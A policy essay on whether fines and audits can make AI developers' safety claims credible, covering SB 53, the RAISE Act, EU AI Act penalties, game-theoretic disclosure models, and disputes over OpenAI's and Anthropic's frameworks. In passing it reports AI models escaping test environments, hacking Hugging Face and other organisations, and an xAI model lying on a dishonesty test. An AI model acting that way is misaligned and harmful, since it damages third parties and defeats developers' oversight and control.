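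Nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that other auditors would have considered matters of judgement, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was. Nearly all the frauds were allegations that the companies settled, so nobody proved that the managers had intended to deceive. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Those estimates later changed to a third and one in ten, which shows how much the result depends on which cases count as fraud.

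In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection relied more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, the SEC and auditors. People were more likely to come forward if their position gave them access to information or if they could earn a reward.

### Certainty and severity

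In 2013, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on whether the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost, but substantial evidence that putting more police in places where they visibly raise the risk of arrest deters crime. He found much less evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction or prison after arrest has the same effect. Applied to safety claims, his review supports raising the audit probability and the detection rate more than raising the sanction probability.

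A probation programme in Hawaii called HOPE quickly punished every missed appointment or failed drug test with a few days in jail. In a randomised trial of 493 people, police arrested 21% of those in the programme for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of the others. But when researchers tested the approach with more than 1,500 people in four other states, they reported in 2016 that it had not significantly reduced new arrests overall. Punishing every small breach may therefore work only under particular conditions.

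The severity of penalties may matter more for companies than Nagin's review suggests. Many offenders don't know what sentence they risk, and a tenth year in prison is remote, but companies know what fines they risk and would have to pay them sooner. The Brazilian model, in which mayors respond about as much to legal penalties as to audits, also suggests that well-informed officials consider how severe the penalties are.

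### When a fine becomes a price

Small fines can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels (then about $3), on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, each time they were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six centres about doubled over the next few weeks and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine, while lateness at the other four did not rise.

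The usual explanation is that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. In Cooter's terms, the centres meant to impose a sanction, but parents treated the fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents learned from the $3 fine that the worst consequence was mild.

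The experiment covered only ten day-care centres and never tested a fine large enough to burden parents. A later study of video-rental customers, published by Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues in 2012, found that people who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next videos on time. Larger fees had more effect, but the effect wore off quickly. The day-care result therefore shows that a small fine can replace a stronger motive for obeying a rule, not that fines generally encourage the conduct they punish.

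### Which findings apply to AI developers

The Danish result probably transfers best to AI, because it depends on who holds the evidence and not on how many people file reports. An auditor can check a process claim against a cloud provider's account of computing use, or an outside evaluator's own copy of its test results, much as a tax authority checks a return against an employer's report. The comparison fails for developers that own their data centres and test their own models. Their claims are more like self-reported income, more than a third of which Danes hid.

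Paying and assigning AI auditors independently should help, as the Gujarat reforms did, but probably by less. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney, while a second AI auditor could only reread the records the first one saw. Rechecks would also be rare. If each of a dozen developers had one audit a year and a regulator rechecked a fifth of them, it would do two or three rechecks a year. An auditor with two clients would face one about every two and a half years.

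The failure of extra inspections in Gujarat is less relevant to choosing which companies to audit, since a regulator with a dozen to watch can visit them all. It matters more for choosing which claims to check at each company. Random checks of minor procedures would resemble visits to factories slightly over the limit, because even if the auditor found a breach, the state might not consider it worth a lawsuit.

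The percentages from Brazil have little bearing on AI, and an 8% change in honesty among a dozen companies would be too small to measure. But AI developers would probably learn from each other's cases even more than mayors learned from their neighbours' audits, because the developers' lawyers all follow the same few cases. The first large penalty for a false safety claim would therefore change what every developer expects, as would a first case that the state lost or settled for a small sum. The Minnesota experiment is a warning about how rich companies might react to the announcement of audits alone, because they too can afford advisers who treat an audit as a negotiation.

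The companies that Dyck and colleagues studied are the most similar to AI developers in size and sophistication. If a third of false safety claims were exposed and every exposed claim led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to deter the $20 million lie. If only half of exposed claims led to a fine, it would have to exceed $120 million. But the one-third detection rate came from a system with compulsory annual audits, a national regulator and lawyers who search for misstatements whenever a share price falls. Financial fraud also tends to surface when a company runs out of money, while there may be no similar event to expose a skipped safety test. One-third is therefore better treated as an optimistic figure for AI developers.

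Research on street crime and on parents who were late to Haifa daycares applies least to AI developers, because it concerns individuals who make quick decisions over small gains or know little about the penalty. Developers weigh large gains with legal advice, and they may also lose customers if a court finds that they lied about safety, a risk the Haifa parents did not face. Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation still applies, since a developer can learn from a statute's low maximum fine how little the state can take from it under that law.

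## Does California's ban on false statements make safety claims more believable?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made it illegal for AI developers to lie about catastrophic risk. If the law made lying unprofitable, readers could trust safety claims without checking them. How close the law comes to this depends on how much a false statement is likely to cost a developer and on what the developer can say instead.

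### What the law forbids

California's section 22757.12 contains two bans. One prohibits any company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The other applies only to large frontier developers and covers statements about carrying out or complying with their safety frameworks. The claim "we ran the test our framework requires" probably falls under both, since running the test is also a way of managing the risk.

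The penalties are in a separate section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which mentions only large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns $100 million a year is forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine if it does, so F is zero unless another law applies.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. Under SB 53, a customer, competitor or watchdog group that discovers a false claim can only pass on the evidence, so the probability of a sanction depends on one office's priorities and budget.

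A developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation from making a false statement. If it skips a test its framework requires and then claims to have run it, the state could seek up to $1 million for the skipped test and up to another $1 million for the false claim.

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only the bans on false statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might therefore avoid a fine for saying it had complied but still be fined for failing to comply.

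Section 22757.12 doesn't define "materially". In US securities law, a misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A California court might similarly ask whether a false safety claim would matter to a customer or official who relied on it. Giving the wrong date for a test would probably not be material, unless the real date was after the model's release. The word "misleading" extends the bans to some statements that are literally true, such as "we tested for biological risks" from a developer that tested only an older version of the model.

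The exception weakens deterrence slightly but protects honest developers much more. In the running example, a liar had a 10% chance of a fine and a truthful developer had a 2% chance, so it took a $250 million fine to deter a lie worth $20 million. Suppose the exception lowers the truthful developer's chance to 0.5%, but also lowers the liar's to 8% because some liars pass off their lies as honest mistakes. The fine needed rises to about $267 million, but a truthful developer's average loss falls from $5 million to about $1.3 million.

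### How amendments weakened the penalty

*SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the good-faith exception. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies report on the risks of internal use confidentially to the state instead of publicly.

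Removing the audits lowered the expected penalty too. In the running example, the overall probability of being fined is 14.5% with audits, so a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $1.45 million. Without audits, the probability falls to 5%, and a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. The amendments cut the fine by a factor of 10, but in this example they would cut the expected penalty by a factor of 29.

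Neither version would deter a lie worth $20 million. The difference between them matters more for small falsehoods, such as an exaggeration that saves a developer a few hundred thousand dollars.

### What people can learn from cheap talk

A claim is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey information, but only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

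Suppose that every model has a true safety score between 0 and 100, that all scores are equally likely, and that only the developer knows the score. The public wants to treat each model according to its true score, but the developer wants the public to treat it as ten points safer. If the public believed the exact scores developers reported, every developer would exaggerate, so the public cannot believe them.

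The public can believe vaguer claims. Suppose developers say only "low" or "high", and everyone understands "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100. The public treats a "low" model as a 15 and a "high" one as a 65, the averages of the two ranges. A developer with a true score of 30 wants its model treated as a 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers with lower scores prefer to say "low" and those with higher scores prefer to say "high", so they all tell the truth even though nobody checks.

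But "high" covers 70% of the scale, so the public learns little from it. The more the developer wants to exaggerate, the less it can credibly say. If it wanted only five extra points, it could credibly use three categories, but if it wanted 25 or more, the public would learn nothing from any claim it made.

Cheap talk is even less likely to be honest when the claim is about whether a test took place. A developer that skipped the test wants people to think it ran the test just as much as one that ran it. If a false claim has no consequences for the developer, both will say they ran the test, so the claim doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

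A dispute over Google in February 2026 shows how hard such answers are to use. Google had promised new evaluations whenever a model update brought a "material increase in performance". Its updated Deep Think mode then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. The later statement may well be true, but a company that had done no further evaluations could have said the same.

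Crawford and Sobel's model covers a single exchange. Real developers have reputations to protect and employees who dislike lying, so they had some reason to be truthful even before SB 53.

### What a penalty adds

In 2009, the economist Navin Kartik studied what happens when lying hurts the liar, and bigger lies hurt more. Claims then carry more information, but they may remain inflated. If every developer exaggerates by ten points, readers subtract ten. A developer that alone reports its exact score then looks ten points worse than it is, so each has a reason to keep exaggerating.

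Developers can't claim more than the top score, so those with true scores of 92 and 99 may both claim 100, and readers can't tell them apart. For process claims, the top of the scale is "We completed all required tests", so developers that tested with very different degrees of care may all say it. When lying costs are higher, developers exaggerate less and readers can distinguish more of them.

A simple calculation shows how belief in a true-or-false claim should rise with the expected penalty. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers ran a required test and truthfully say so. The other 40 did not run it. Their gains from lying are spread evenly between nothing and $40 million, and each lies if its gain exceeds the expected penalty. The chance that a claim is true is then 60 divided by the total number of developers who say they ran the test.

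| Expected penalty | Developers that lie | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60% |
| $0.1 million | 39.9 | 60.1% |
| $1 million | 39 | 60.6% |
| $10 million | 30 | 66.7% |
| $20 million | 20 | 75% |
| $30 million | 10 | 85.7% |
| $40 million | 0 | 100% |

The row for $0.1 million represents SB 53's maximum fine with a 10% chance of a penalty. This expected penalty raises the chance that a claim is true by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The original $10 million maximum would have raised it by about half a point. SB 53 would have a larger effect if most lies were worth little. If gains from lying ranged from nothing to $500,000, the same expected penalty would deter eight of the 40 liars and make claims 65% likely to be true.

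The table probably overstates the effect of large penalties, because a claim that more people believe is more valuable to a liar. If the gains from lying rose in proportion to belief, an expected penalty of $20 million would raise belief to 72% instead of 75%. Eliminating lies would take an expected penalty of about $67 million instead of $40 million.

Readers also have to know roughly how often the state punishes false claims. If they hear that California has banned lying about AI safety and assume it enforces the ban vigorously, they will trust claims more than they should.

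### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately considered a different case in 1981, in which a company can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it says. Suppose four developers ran 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of their required tests. If all four stay silent, a reader can only assume that each ran the average, 62.5%. The developer that ran all its tests therefore gains by saying so. The average for the other three is then 50%, so the one that ran 75% also discloses its figure. The average for the remaining two is 37.5%, so the one that ran 50% does the same, and readers can infer that the one still silent ran the fewest tests.

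Likewise, a suspicious reader will assume the least impressive facts that would make a vague statement true. If a developer says "we ran at least a quarter of our tests," the reader will assume it ran exactly a quarter.

AI developers can lie, however, and SB 53 doesn't make lying unprofitable. They also have innocent reasons for saying little, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping details of their security from hackers. SB 53, like the Illinois law, lets them redact published documents for such reasons, but they must keep the originals for five years.

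Readers may also be too trusting. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with bad news often withheld it, and that the other participants were not suspicious enough of their silence.

### Why a ban may reward vagueness

SB 53 punishes developers for false statements, but they can avoid penalties by saying little. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and they are probably safest not mentioning it in interviews or blog posts.

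Suppose a developer has skipped a test. Falsely claiming to have run it is worth $20 million. A vague sentence, such as "we assess biological risks as appropriate", is worth $8 million and carries no risk of a fine. Admitting that it skipped the test is worth nothing. Once the expected penalty for lying exceeds $12 million, the developer switches from the lie to the vague sentence, but still doesn't admit that it skipped the test.

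The vague sentence helps developers that didn't run the test only if some that did run it also use the sentence. In the example with 100 developers, if all 60 that ran the test say so precisely, readers will soon learn that a vague developer didn't run it. But if lawyers persuade 20 of those 60 to be vague, a third of the vague statements will come from developers that ran the test, and readers won't be able to tell which ones.

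SB 53's fine is too small to push many honest developers into making vague safety claims, just as it is too small to deter large lies. A 2% chance of wrongly paying $1 million would cost a developer $20,000 on average, and the good-faith exception should make that chance smaller. A fine of $250 million, or lawsuits under other laws, would give honest developers more reason to be vague.

The ban on misleading statements also puts some limits on vague wording. If a company says it runs tests "as appropriate" but never runs any, a prosecutor could argue that the statement misled readers. But the prosecutor would have to show how readers understood it, which is harder than showing that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run.

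A more serious version of the objection is that SB 53 makes large developers keep the promises in their frameworks, so a company that promises less has less to violate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. He concluded that OpenAI had probably broken the law, but objected that it would be punished for making good commitments and for being honest about not having met them.

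### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), rated the model "High" in cybersecurity. Models at that level could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but chose the rating because it could not rule that out.

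OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out safeguards for models rated High. Some protect against *misalignment*, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group said OpenAI had therefore broken commitments that SB 53 made legally binding.

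OpenAI's answer relied on a note in the system card, in which the company said it had recently realised that its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The company said it had meant to require them only for models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed the result, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

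Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed, as did Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The critics had another argument, which holds even if OpenAI's reading is correct. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule this ability out and should have assumed that the model had it. OpenAI had followed that rule for the model's hacking ability. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to find new results after tens of hours of work. This weakens the case for assuming that the model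 lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model had it in OpenAI's sense, since OpenAI had set no threshold.

The disagreement was mostly about what the framework meant, since the facts were hardly in dispute. OpenAI said that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would be inadequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks would require. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI had come close to admitting that they were incomplete.

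So an auditor would not have settled the matter by reading every log. The most useful evidence would be drafts and emails from 2025 showing whether the framework's writers had intended the condition about autonomy. Outsiders cannot see these without a subpoena or the company's permission.

California could have pursued OpenAI for breaking its framework or for making a false statement about compliance. The first case looks easier to win, because the state would have to convince a court that the framework required the safeguards, and good faith would be no defence. In the second, the state would also have to overcome the argument that OpenAI's reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. OpenAI had explained that reading in public, which would help it argue good faith.

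The critics got most of their evidence from the same openness, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint. Suppose a developer that has broken its framework has a 5% chance of a $1 million fine if it says nothing and a 30% chance if it explains what it did. Explaining raises its expected fine from $50,000 to $300,000. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a lower fine for those who report themselves can remove this added cost. Here, that fine would have to be below about $167,000. SB 53 makes fines depend on severity and doesn't mention a discount for self-reporting.

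The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) that the models had operated independently for days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The incident meant that OpenAI could no longer easily rely on the condition it had described in February, though it doesn't show that Johnston was right then about a less capable model.

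By July there was a second argument about wording. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it, but conceded that the phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether they had.

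In August, OpenAI said its upcoming system Astra might have reached the Critical level and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned training run. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

### Does compulsory publication prevent vagueness?

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law doesn't let large developers stay silent. Besides publishing risk summaries for each new model, a large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its cybersecurity and the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported the law, argued that these rules prevent companies from quietly abandoning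 their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies.

The rules list the topics that a framework must cover, which makes some omissions easy to notice. But they don't say how precise the framework must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can cover a topic by saying that it takes appropriate steps.

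The 30-day rule also appears to let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change almost a month later. Until then, the public would judge the release by a promise the company had already dropped, although leaving the old version online might itself be misleading.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

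The new document is heavily qualified. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable". Most of its levels for loss of control over a model "remain exploratory". Its highest level for cyberattacks closely resembles the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework but omits the explicit promise to halt development. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development when the risk is acceptable.

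The older document was also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised that document's sections on safeguards for not specifying how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

Dividing the promises between two documents may change which broken promises are illegal. If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework does not in itself violate the law, but falsely claiming to have kept it does, because the claim concerns how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might also argue that the new document incorporates parts of the Preparedness Framework, since it refers readers to that framework for details of how OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model.

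Anthropic had made a similar division before SB 53 took effect. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. If she is right, even a perfect audit would reveal little about the model's safety.

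Anthropic then weakened the voluntary policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also turned some of the policy's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. SB 53's penalties are unlikely to be the reason, because Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in the other document. The company said that if it alone paused, less careful competitors would take the lead.

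Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave as one reason that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it. In the deterrence model, a strict promise raises the gain from a false claim. Suppose admitting a model has crossed a threshold would cost a developer $200 million in delays under a strict policy, but only $5 million in extra reporting under a weaker one. With a 10% chance of a penalty, the fine needed to deter a false denial falls from $2 billion to $50 million.

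A weaker promise can therefore make a developer's statements about its models more believable, but it protects the public less if a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund accept this tradeoff with reservations. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also value the new reports on overall risk that Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, which will cover some models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still largely judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting.

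Some promises have become more precise. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it would halt any process that triggered a security alert unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An auditor could check the logs to see whether OpenAI followed that rule. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, so a company that falsely claimed to do the same could save a lot on computing.

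An earlier case shows why developers might still avoid precise promises. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher could point to the conflict because xAI had committed to a number. If the company had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have pointed to a conflict.

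Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the standards used to judge them, and points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices in law. Requiring developers to report each test as full, shortened or skipped could avoid part of that disagreement, and would also reduce the number of audits needed. Developers would still choose their tests and could promise fewer of them, but they could no longer use the words "as appropriate" to excuse skipping one.

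## How large are the fines beside developers' revenues?

A precise reporting rule deters lies only if breaking it costs more than it saves. Three US states have set their maximum fines for false AI safety claims in dollars, while the European Union has set its maximum mainly as a share of a company's turnover.

### The maximum fines

The table lists the fines now in law, followed by two earlier versions that legislators passed but later weakened or lost to a veto.

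| Law | Maximum fine | Start or fate |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027, with most duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
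| New York, RAISE Act, first version | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for each later one | Replaced in 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a large frontier developer can be liable for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework, the same four violations that SB 53 penalises. Illinois adds a fifth, failing to have the yearly audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

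That fifth penalty may be too small to make a dishonest developer accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that refused one could pay the maximum fine for a first violation and be no worse off. It would have even more reason to refuse if the audit might expose a $20 million lie. But the refusal would be easy to notice, because the developer would have no audit report to publish.

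According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, which brought them close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed for lower penalties. Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. But these fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that lied about skipping a test would not have faced them if the violation led to no such harm or threat.

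### Ten minutes of revenue

OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A $1 million fine is 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. For a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer, the same fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours.

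Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the figure in the registration statement for its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes earlier figures from the same filings, which show how quickly a fixed maximum fine shrinks relative to revenue as revenue grows.

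| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About $1.4 billion | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 16 minutes |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Under 8 minutes |

California enacted SB 53 in late September 2025. A year later, its maximum fine was a twelfth as large relative to Anthropic's revenue. To keep the ratio constant, the legislature would have had to raise the maximum from $1 million to about $12 million.

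A fine that is tiny compared with revenue can still deter, because the deterrence condition depends on the fine's size relative to the gain from lying. But that gain tends to grow with revenue. Suppose that releasing a model a week early raises the company's revenue for that week by 5%. The increase would have been about $2.3 million at Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2025, and about $65 million at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The gain would be smaller than the added revenue, because some of that money would go on running the model, but the maximum fine would have been the same in both periods.

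By this standard, the $20 million gain in the running example is modest. OpenAI takes in that much in three and a half hours.

Inflation erodes fixed maximums even where companies grow slowly. In 2025 New York raised its maximum fine for a company convicted of a felony from $10,000 to $80,000. The same law allows a fine of up to three times what the company gained, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* (2025). A maximum tied to the gain never needs updating. For a lie that gained a company $20 million, it would be $60 million, which would deter the lie if the overall probability of a penalty were above one-third, but not if it were 10%.

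### How many violations would it take?

Even if the developer in the running example knew that a court would fine it $1 million once, lying would still leave it with $19 million. A state would have to prove many violations before the fines added up to a deterrent. The next table shows how many, assuming each violation drew the maximum fine.

| Overall probability of a penalty | Total fine must exceed | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York or Illinois |
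|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | 21 | 8 |
| 14.5% | $138 million | 138 | 47 |
| 10% | $200 million | 201 | 68 |
| 5% | $400 million | 401 | 135 |

Whether a prosecutor could reach such numbers depends on what counts as one violation. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty "per violation" but has no rule for counting them. Suppose a developer falsely claims in its release report to have run a test, repeats the claim on its website and includes it in four quarterly summaries to the state. A court could count six violations, one for each document, or treat them all as a single deception and count one. If it counted each day the claim stayed on the website, the total would pass 200 in less than seven months.

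Counting violations by the day looks the least likely, at least in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly set a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to file an ownership statement or to correct false information in it. A defence lawyer would point out that the legislators did not write a daily penalty for false safety claims. California courts have more experience of counting violations under consumer-protection law, but those penalties are separate from SB 53's.

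New York and Illinois also leave open what makes a violation "subsequent". The term could cover any violation after the first, including a second one in the same lawsuit, or only violations that a developer commits after a court has penalised it for an earlier one. On the second reading, a developer facing its first lawsuit would pay at most $1 million for each violation, and New York would need as many violations as California.

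The three states could each sue over the same conduct, since developers publish one set of claims for the whole country. Suppose that in 2028 a developer skips a test required by its framework and says it ran the test. That is two violations in each state. The maximum would be $2 million in California and, on the reading of "subsequent" that allows larger fines, $4 million each in New York and Illinois. Even if all three states were certain to win, the total of $10 million would be half the gain.

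These are also maximums, which the states reserve for the most severe violations. A low maximum may also make a sanction less likely. A case against a developer with good lawyers could easily cost the state more than $1 million, so an Attorney General who must justify the office's spending has a reason not to sue. In Illinois, however, the fine would go into a fund that belongs to the Attorney General's office, which gives the office a small reason to sue.

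### A fine that grows with the company

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. A fine of that size deters a lie worth $20 million once the overall probability of being fined passes 1.3%. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the 3% as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, Google DeepMind's maximum would be more than $10 billion, because its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

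But the EU rule covers false safety claims less directly than the state laws do. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, or that refuses access to a model. It contains no general ban on misleading the public about safety. The fine would clearly apply if a developer falsely told the Commission that it had run a test, but if the developer made that claim only in a blog post, the Commission would have to connect the post to some other duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

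The 3% refers to turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum fine lags far behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the same months of 2026. 3% of those figures is $77 million and about $1 billion, so the maximum fine could be about thirteen times as large for a decision in 2027 as for one in 2026. A slow investigation therefore raises the maximum for any developer that keeps growing, although delay usually weakens deterrence.

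*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission had so far only requested information, and the investigations could be delayed until January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents.

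### What regulators actually collect

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has the longest record of revenue-linked fines. Since May 2018, it has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. By January 2026, regulators had imposed about €7.1 billion (roughly $8 billion) in fines across all companies, according to an annual survey by the law firm DLA Piper. At Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine for a single serious violation would be $14 billion.

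The largest GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. It was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, or a little over a quarter of the GDPR maximum. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum fine on an AI developer with $50 billion in revenue, the developer would pay about $400 million. The overall probability needed to deter the $20 million lie would then rise from 1.3% to about 5%.

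Courts have reduced or annulled some of these fines. In 2020, an Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine on the national postal service because the regulator had not attributed the violation to any particular person in the company. The same year, a German court cut a €9.55 million fine on the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000.

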